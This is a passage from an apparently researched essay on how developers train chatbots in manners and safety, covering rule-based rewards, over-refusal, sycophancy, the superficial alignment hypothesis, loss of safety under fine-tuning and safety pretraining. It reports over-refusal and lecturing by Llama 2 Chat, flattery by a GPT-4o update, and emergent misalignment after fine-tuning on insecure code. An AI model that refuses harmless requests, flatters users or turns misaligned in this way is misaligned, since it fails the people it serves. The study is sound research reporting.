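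Glaese and colleagues kept each rule short and understandable without the others so that raters could take it in quickly. Such short rules leave out the exceptions that manners depend on. One rule barred Sparrow from claiming to have feelings. Read strictly, it forbids "I'm sorry about your father", though the phrase is acceptable. The researchers say their list was far from complete. They also found that rules applied to single replies can leave or even worsen unfair patterns across many replies, since each reply may be acceptable on its own.

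Asking people about every rule is slow, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) shifted much of the work to a model. Developers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and used no human labels of harmful replies. A model criticised and revised its own replies using a principle from the list, and the developers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training for harmlessness. People still rated replies for helpfulness.

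One aim of *Constitutional AI* was to replace evasive replies, a side effect of the developers' earlier training with human feedback, with explanations of why the model objects to a harmful request. Written principles also let developers change the rules without collecting new human labels. But a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to interpret what counts as harm, so two companies could use the same sentence and get models with different manners.

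### Adding rule scores to the reward

OpenAI's later method is closer to a detailed set of instructions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divide good conduct into small statements that are easy to check, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judgemental language. A language model reads each reply and estimates the probability φᵢ that statement *i* is true. The total reward is

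*R* = *r*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*, *y*),

where *r* is the ordinary reward model's score and *w*ᵢ is the weight of statement *i*, positive for good features and negative for bad ones.

Suppose two replies answer the bereaved user. Reply A explains the cancellation in full, so the reward model gives it 2.0, but it also lectures the user about grief. If the weight for lecturing is −1.0 and the grader assigns an 80% probability that the reply lectures, A loses 0.8 and ends with 1.2. Reply B is a little less thorough, so the reward model gives it 1.6, but it acknowledges the loss, which adds 0.5 for a total of 2.1. B therefore beats A by 0.9, although A led by 0.4 on the reward model's score alone.

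Developers could choose the weights by hand, but Mu and colleagues fitted them. A model wrote four replies to each prompt, for instance one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. For every pair, they then minimised

max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better)).

In the example, this is 1 + 1.2 − 2.1, or 0.1, so fitting would still push the two replies slightly further apart. Each type of reply has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in a couple of minutes. The researchers used just 518 human-labelled replies to adjust the grader's instructions.

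The system first classifies each prompt by whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with care, as when a user talks about self-harm. The rules depend on this classification. For example, a careful refusal should include an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state.

Unlike the Grounded Observer's rules, these affect the model only through training, so nothing intercepts a lecture if the model writes one anyway.

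### What an F1 of 97.1 measures

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One had trained only on helpfulness ratings, another had also trained on human safety ratings, and the third used rule-based rewards. Researchers from the team judged replies to 283 prompts that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal, without seeing which model had written each reply.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
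|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

This F1 combines the first two columns the way a classifier's F1 combines precision and recall, so a model gets a high score only if it avoids both unsafe content and needless refusals. The model with human ratings was the safest, but it had a lower F1 than the model with rules because it refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3%.

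The lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety ratings, is within the margin of error. The difference was clearer in a second test, which used unsafe prompts from real conversations. An automatic check found no unsafe content in 69.3% of replies from the helpfulness-only model, 96.0% from the model trained with rules and 99.8% from the model trained with human ratings. Still, OpenAI's researchers wrote the rules, judged the replies and supplied the baseline, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage.

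The researchers measured how politely the model refuses separately from the two columns, by counting refusals without lecturing, rambling or other faults. In their medium-sized models, 93.8% of refusals had the ideal style after training with human ratings and 76.7% after training with rules. Human ratings therefore did better on the part of the experiment nearest to manners, even though a grader based on the rules did the scoring. Training with rules also gave poor results at first on careful refusals about self-harm, which improved once the researchers included more such prompts.

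The grader has to be capable too. In tests, the largest one classified 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. Even a good grader needs statements with fairly clear answers. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for something like essay quality, and suggest leaving that to human ratings and using rules for what is easy to check. Tact would need the same split, with a rule checking for an apology and people judging whether it sounds sincere.

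### Refusals and lectures

Over-refusal can start with a small imbalance in the ratings. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human safety ratings, it refused every harmless request in their test and so achieved a perfect safety score. Annotators had seen many good refusals of bad requests, but only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a bad refusal, so refusals had three times as many positive examples as negative ones. The safety ratings caused this over-refusal even though they made up just 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the data by inserting about 50 stock refusals as bad answers to harmless requests. The human-rated model in the table was trained on the corrected data.

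Annotators with a narrow outlook can also do damage. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. They presumably meant to reward kindness, but the reward model would have learned to give higher scores to replies that included the number.

Meta found that Llama 2 Chat refused more harmless requests as the share of safety data grew. These refusals were rare in ordinary use, at about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 prompts chosen for alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. The chat model also tended to preach. It declined to write a silly guide that would convince somebody the moon landing was faked, saying that such misinformation could be disrespectful to the people involved. It rightly refused to write a scam email, but then urged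 everybody to use the internet for positive purposes.

Refusing harmless requests and lecturing users are separate faults that need separate remedies. Examples of harmless requests that deserve an answer teach the model when to refuse, and a penalty for judgemental language teaches it to refuse without lecturing. A model trained only on the examples will refuse the right requests but still scold the people who make them.

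### Flattery learned from approval

The opposite excess is flattery. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model will learn this preference, and the chatbot will learn to flatter. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that replies in existing comparison data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's views. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

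In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model praised and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

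Giving more weight to user approval can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 2.0 on the main reward and the flattering one 1.6, and users would give them approval scores of 0.2 and 0.9. If the system adds approval with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, 2.06 to 1.87. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 2.5 to 2.2, although the main reward hasn't changed.

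Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and it relied on the good results over the testers' concerns. A user trial is a poor way to detect flattery because the people being flattered are the ones who rate the model.

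Later measurements suggest that the problem extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Newer models may behave differently, but any developer who trains on users' approval faces the same temptation to reward flattery.

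Written rules can counter sycophancy to some extent. A developer could penalise a reply that abandons a correct answer when the user objects, since a grader can check for this where the answer is known. The grader has no known answer to check against when a user asks whether their poem is good. A tactful friend might praise one line and suggest cutting another, and the reward has to score that kind of reply above both false praise and a blunt verdict.

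### Published rules and the case for judgement

Developers now publish long accounts of how their models should behave and use them in training. One is the Model Spec, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since revised. It ranks instructions by authority and includes a rule against sycophancy. Some of its rules always hold, while others, including many about tone, are defaults that an operator or user can change. A blunt style can therefore be right for a user who asks for it but wrong for someone who has just reported a death.

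Models can also learn to consult such rules before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method. A model first receives the relevant safety policy with a prompt, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. The developers then fine-tune it on this reasoning and the answer with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules itself. In a later stage, a second model that can see the policy scores the answers. OpenAI reported better resistance to manipulation and fewer needless refusals. Such reasoning suits rules with exceptions, though models can still misapply them, as GPT-5.5 did on SafePyramid.

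Anthropic's early constitution for Claude was a list of principles, but the one it published in January 2026 is a long essay in which Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and favours good judgement over strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Claude also uses the document to generate training examples and to rank possible replies. On manners, Anthropic argues that training a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. Such a rule would produce the preachy reply that sends a man with a phone contract to a counsellor.

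Strict rules still have advantages, several of which the constitution acknowledges. Outsiders can predict what a rule requires, notice when a model breaks it, and expect it to hold when someone tries to argue the model out of following it. Judgement is harder to check, because a developer can defend almost any reply as a reasonable reading of the situation.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants without a longer list, but more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. This supports using both general and detailed principles, though the experiment concerned harm and not tact. For manners, a reasonable approach would be to state the aim generally, give examples of where it applies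 and where it doesn't, and keep firm rules for faults that a grader can recognise.

Companies write nearly all of these documents themselves, but they have begun to ask the public for input. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the resulting principles. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and performed about as well on language and mathematics. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and changed parts of the Model Spec in response.

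People can object to a written principle, as they can to the policies given to guard models, but they agree more easily on its wording than on how to apply it. Nearly everybody might vote for a chatbot that treats grieving people with compassion, even if voters in one country expect a long expression of sympathy and voters in another would find one intrusive.

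## How lasting the added behaviour is, and teaching norms earlier

How a model behaves after learning manners through fine-tuning or rewards depends on how firmly it learned them. One well-known view is that this training changes very little, because the base model could already behave well and only needed to learn which way of speaking to use.

### A way of speaking the model already had

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on 1,000 examples, without any training on human feedback.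 Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and did the same in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The workers judged each reply as a whole, so the results are only weak evidence about tact in particular.

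Thirteen of LIMA's training examples showed the model declining all or part of a bad request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA replied safely to 24, including 18 of the 20 without malicious intent but only six of the ten with it. The few examples had taught it to decline bad requests, but it did not always recognise them, especially when the intent was implicit.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned chatbot answer 1,000 prompts, then checked, word by word, how highly the base model would have ranked the chatbot's choice. For Llama 2 7B, the chatbot's word was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The words that tuning had made much more likely were mostly stylistic, including "Thank", "glad", "sorry" and "However". The two models mostly agreed on facts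 and names.

These percentages understate how much tuning matters. At each position, the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far, including its courteous opening. The test therefore shows only that a base model can continue a good answer the tuned model has started. In a reply of 200 words, 7.8% is about 16 places where the base model would probably have produced something else, and a single different word near the start can change the rest of the reply.

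Lin and colleagues also tried to get good answers from base models without any tuning. They wrote a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polished chatbot. In one example, a user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the answer comforts the user and suggests something better to do. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

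| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with the prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With plainly written examples and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18, so the style of the examples seems to matter a lot. This may also explain why a bare safety instruction had so little effect on the base models in *UniDetox*. However, the researchers had modelled their examples on how ChatGPT and GPT-4 typically respond, and those two models were also the judges.

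### The first few words

If tuning mostly changes style, a few words at the start of a reply might have much the same effect as tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which wrote harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When they began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A harmful answer seldom follows a refusal in written text, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining.

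The tuned version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see where tuning had changed the model, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at each position in a harmful reply. The divergence was much higher in the first few positions than later on. KL divergence is the average of log(*p* ÷ *q*), weighted by *p*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to a word. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and 1.76 if the tuned model starts with a refusal 90% of the time and the base model 10% of the time.

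The researchers trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals begin by refusing, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no replies that start badly and recover. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's own replies to such requests open with a refusal, it almost never produces harmful continuations, so training rarely penalises them. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, training changed the model's behaviour further into the reply.

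The first words of a reply determine much less about its manners than about whether it refuses. Little can go wrong after "I cannot", but "I'm sorry about your father" can be followed by advice about the phone contract or by a lecture on grief. A model that had learned only to open kindly could easily turn preachy. Deeper training might need examples in which a reply starts to lecture, then stops and answers the question.

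### What the hypothesis leaves out

Later work supports the hypothesis for style but not for everything that training adds. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while performance on tasks such as mathematics kept rising as a power of the number of examples. The fine-tuned models could also learn and use facts from after their pretraining. When people are asked which reply they prefer, their answers may reflect the improvements in style but not the other gains.

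Style and substance are also hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of training that mainly restyles answers and added only that part to a base model. The model then worked through problems in steps and answered correctly more often. Starting an answer with words such as "To find" changed how it approached the problem.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it by the length of a computer program. If θ stands for a model's weights and δ for a target score on task *T*, then

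*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ.

The program may contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so the measure puts all three on one scale. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. For some of the tasks tested, a program of 151 kilobytes, not much larger than the PALMS dataset, was enough for strong performance.

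Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, while the post-trained version reached the same level with a program several orders of magnitude shorter. On this account, a model gains the ability in pretraining, and post-training makes it easy to reach. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not manners.

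Safety training can affect more than the first few words of a reply, and how far its effect reaches seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with ordinary DPO, using 200 unsafe replies to measure how strongly each suppressed unsafe words. Across three models, the staged method's total effect was about three times as large. Between positions 20 and 100 in the reply, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with ordinary DPO.

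A model may also detect more about its own replies than its behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into unfinished replies and examined the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart by these activations as the replies grew longer. If the same is true of tactless replies, a model could use that signal to correct itself partway through.

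### Dispositions without deliberation

Training could reach every word of a reply and still teach the wrong kind of thing. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that it gives models habits of response but no ability to weigh one norm against another. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict.
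2. Each norm gives a reason to act that a stronger reason can override. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of breaking a promise to prevent a serious accident. Settling such a conflict means weighing how relevant and how strong each norm is in the situation.
3. People can do this. They often go by intuition, especially when hurried or stressed, but they can also stop, notice the conflict and overrule their first response.
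4. Preference training, such as RLHF, reinforces certain replies to certain kinds of prompt. The resulting dispositions extend to similar prompts, but they include no process for weighing norms.
5. When an unfamiliar prompt brings two norms into conflict, the model therefore follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly.

Millière concludes that more training of the same kind will fix only the cases developers already know about. His main evidence is that people can still get chatbots to break their norms, often by setting one norm against another.

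Such conflicts arise over manners even without any bad intent. If the bereaved user asked whether he should have noticed his father's symptoms sooner, an honest reply might differ from a kind one. On this argument, a model with habits of both reassuring people and giving accurate medical information would follow whichever habit his phrasing happened to trigger.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. A network has no separate step for weighing norms, but it might still have learned to weigh them while predicting a reply. The Llama model that learned taarof through DPO improved both where the custom applied and where it was out of place, so preference training can teach some sensitivity to context. This is weak evidence against Millière, because the test scenarios resembled the training ones and he accepts that dispositions extend to similar cases. His comparison with people is also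 indirect, because it draws on research into moral psychology and fraud rather than an experiment that gave people and models the same conflicts.

Models that reason in text before they answer can still mishandle conflicts between norms, even though they seem to deliberate. When Millière tested DeepSeek R1 on several such conflicts, its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern that its answer didn't reflect. In other cases R1 refused to answer, but its reasoning had already disclosed what the answer withheld. OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o on one benchmark but still failed in 28% of cases. Millière says that real deliberation would require a model to detect the conflict, weigh each norm, resolve the conflict on principle, and then act on the result, but R1 often failed at the last step.

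These trials were a few chosen examples, without failure rates, and both models are now far behind the best. R1 had also learned to reason mainly from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Its failures show that general reasoning skill doesn't automatically extend to norms, but they don't show that models can't be taught to reason about norms. Millière himself calls OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written policies, a promising step.

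Newer results partly support him. GPT-5.5 still misapplied many of the SafePyramid rules that have exceptions, and on SafeWorld, stating the relevant norms first helped a small model much more than reasoning freely. Reasoning probably has to focus on the norms to improve manners, and the reply still has to follow from that reasoning.

### What later training does to earlier manners

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot for their own work, and even harmless fine-tuning can undo some of its earlier training. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, fine-tuned four models on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, then gave them requests from four safety datasets. On one of these datasets, the share of Llama 3's replies that a guard model flagged as harmful rose from 10.5% to 22.9% after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

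A common remedy is to mix some of the original safety examples into the new training data, but developers rarely publish those examples. Fang and colleagues had each model generate its own instead. The model writes requests related to safety and answers them, a guard model looks for unsafe answers, and the researchers revise those. These examples then make up a share *r* of the new training data, which amounts to minimising

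task loss + (*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)) × safety loss.

With *r* at 10%, the second term has a weight of about 0.11. The table shows the average share of harmful replies after fine-tuning.

| Model | New task only | With 10% self-generated safety data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% |

Replaying the model's own answers, which gives generative replay its name, did little for Llama 3. Without filtering or revision, it reduced harmful replies only to 5.91%. Most of the improvement came from revising the bad answers, which is new safety training rather than preservation of the old. In one test with Llama 3, raising the share of replay from 10% to 30% increased harmful replies from 0.86% to 8.07%. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point, but Mistral lost about nine points on a test of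 resolving pronouns. A model that gives few harmful replies may also still refuse too many harmless requests.

Another approach protects the relevant weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, introduced GuardSpace, which runs harmful prompts through the model, finds the parts of each weight matrix most involved in processing them, and freezes those parts. The rest supply a trainable adapter, *BA*. A further matrix, *P*, filters what reaches the adapter, so that a layer computes

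(*W*′ + *BAP*)*x*,

where *W*′ is the frozen part and *x* is the incoming activation. The researchers choose *P* so that *Px* is zero for the harmful prompts they collected. Whatever the adapter learns then has no effect on those prompts. After Llama 2 7B Chat had trained on school mathematics, GuardSpace left 3.6% of replies harmful, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and accuracy was slightly higher.

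This would be difficult to apply to manners. Harmful requests are a small and fairly distinctive set, so a developer can block the adapter on them and still train on everything else. Tone matters in almost every message, and if *P* blocked the adapter on all of them, the model could not learn the new task.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it behave worse in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The model seems to have learned the apparent intention behind the code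 as well as the code itself. Fine-tuning a chatbot on contemptuous customer-service transcripts might likewise affect more than its tone, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Why the type of later training matters

The damage may depend on how the model learns the new task. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives the model 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 for an incorrect one. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the average rate of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after this training but rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

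They explain this with the formula for the ideal result of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by exp(*g* ÷ β), where *g* is its chance of success and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a model answers politely half the time and bluntly half the time. If both styles solve 60% of problems, training doesn't change the split. If blunt answers instead solve 70% and β is 0.1, their share rises to 73%. Training therefore preserves safety or politeness as long as that trait is unrelated to getting the right answer.

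The formula is less reassuring at the settings used in practice. Cho and colleagues trained with β at 0.001 or lower, where even a tiny difference in success between styles would eventually lead the model to use one style almost exclusively. Real training stops well before that point, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

These comparisons also have weaknesses. The two supervised models came from other teams and had trained on different data. Several of the models in the verifiable-reward group started as base models, which had little safety training to lose. The fairest comparison is between three models that all began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the largest set of prompts, the original model wrote harmful replies 9.9% of the time, compared with 15.7% after training with verifiable rewards and 27.5% and 50.3% for the two supervised models. Training with verifiable rewards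 therefore did some damage on that set, but much less than supervised training did, and it barely changed the rate on the other four sets.

### Putting norms into pretraining

If later training adds manners only superficially and further training can remove them, developers could try teaching them from the start. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested several ways to do this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The best was conditional training, which works like the control tokens in the 2020 BlenderBot experiment. The researchers used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, and then gave the model the "good" tag when generating text.

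This reduced unwanted text up to tenfold with little loss of general ability. The researchers also trained models normally at first and introduced the feedback only for the last half or last tenth of the training text. These models were more toxic than those that had the tags throughout, which is the most direct evidence that the same feedback works better early, though the models were very small.

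*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, extended the idea to models of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers filtered and tagged harmful text, had models rewrite it with context that explained the harm, and added examples of refusals and moral education. Attempts to elicit harmful replies succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, with no loss on general tasks. The rewritten text was about 100 billion tokens, more than 100,000 times the size of LIMA's training set.

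A model may also learn how to behave from descriptions of AI in its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with varying amounts of synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Extra text about good behaviour lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Ordinary post-training reduced the difference between the models but did not eliminate it. Adding the text only near the end of pretraining gave much of the benefit, so trying the method would take far less compute.

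*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, instead supports adding safety data early. The researchers introduced the data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Starting earlier was generally better, most clearly when the models were later fine-tuned on harmless data, and it didn't increase over-refusal. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so both could be right. Text added late may be enough to change how a model answers, even if adding it earlier makes the change harder to undo.

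None of this shows that a developer should skip the later layers. Training BlenderBot to change the subject, the "baked-in" method, worked less well when it started in pretraining than when it was added in fine-tuning. Pretraining is also the most expensive stage to repeat. A company that finds its chatbot's condolences offend users in one country can edit a prompt the same day or fine-tune an adapter within hours, but it won't pretrain the model again.

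### From harm to manners

Nearly all of these experiments measured harmful or toxic replies, and manners may behave differently. Tone should be easier to add, because improvements in style level off after about 100 examples and the words in polite openings are among those that tuning changes most.

Courtesy may also be easier to lose than refusals. A set of mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so fine-tuning on it weakens refusals only as a side effect. But every worked solution has a tone, so supervised fine-tuning on terse solutions directly trains the model to be terse as well as to do mathematics. Training with verifiable rewards might do less damage to courtesy because the reward depends only on the answer, unless courteous replies happen to be wrong more often.

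Tagging looks like the most useful pretraining method for manners because it keeps rude text in the data, and a model needs examples of rudeness to recognise an insult or write a villain. But the tags come from a classifier, so any mistakes about dialect or culture would enter the model at the stage that is hardest to revise. A tag also has to mark a sentence as good or bad regardless of who is being addressed.
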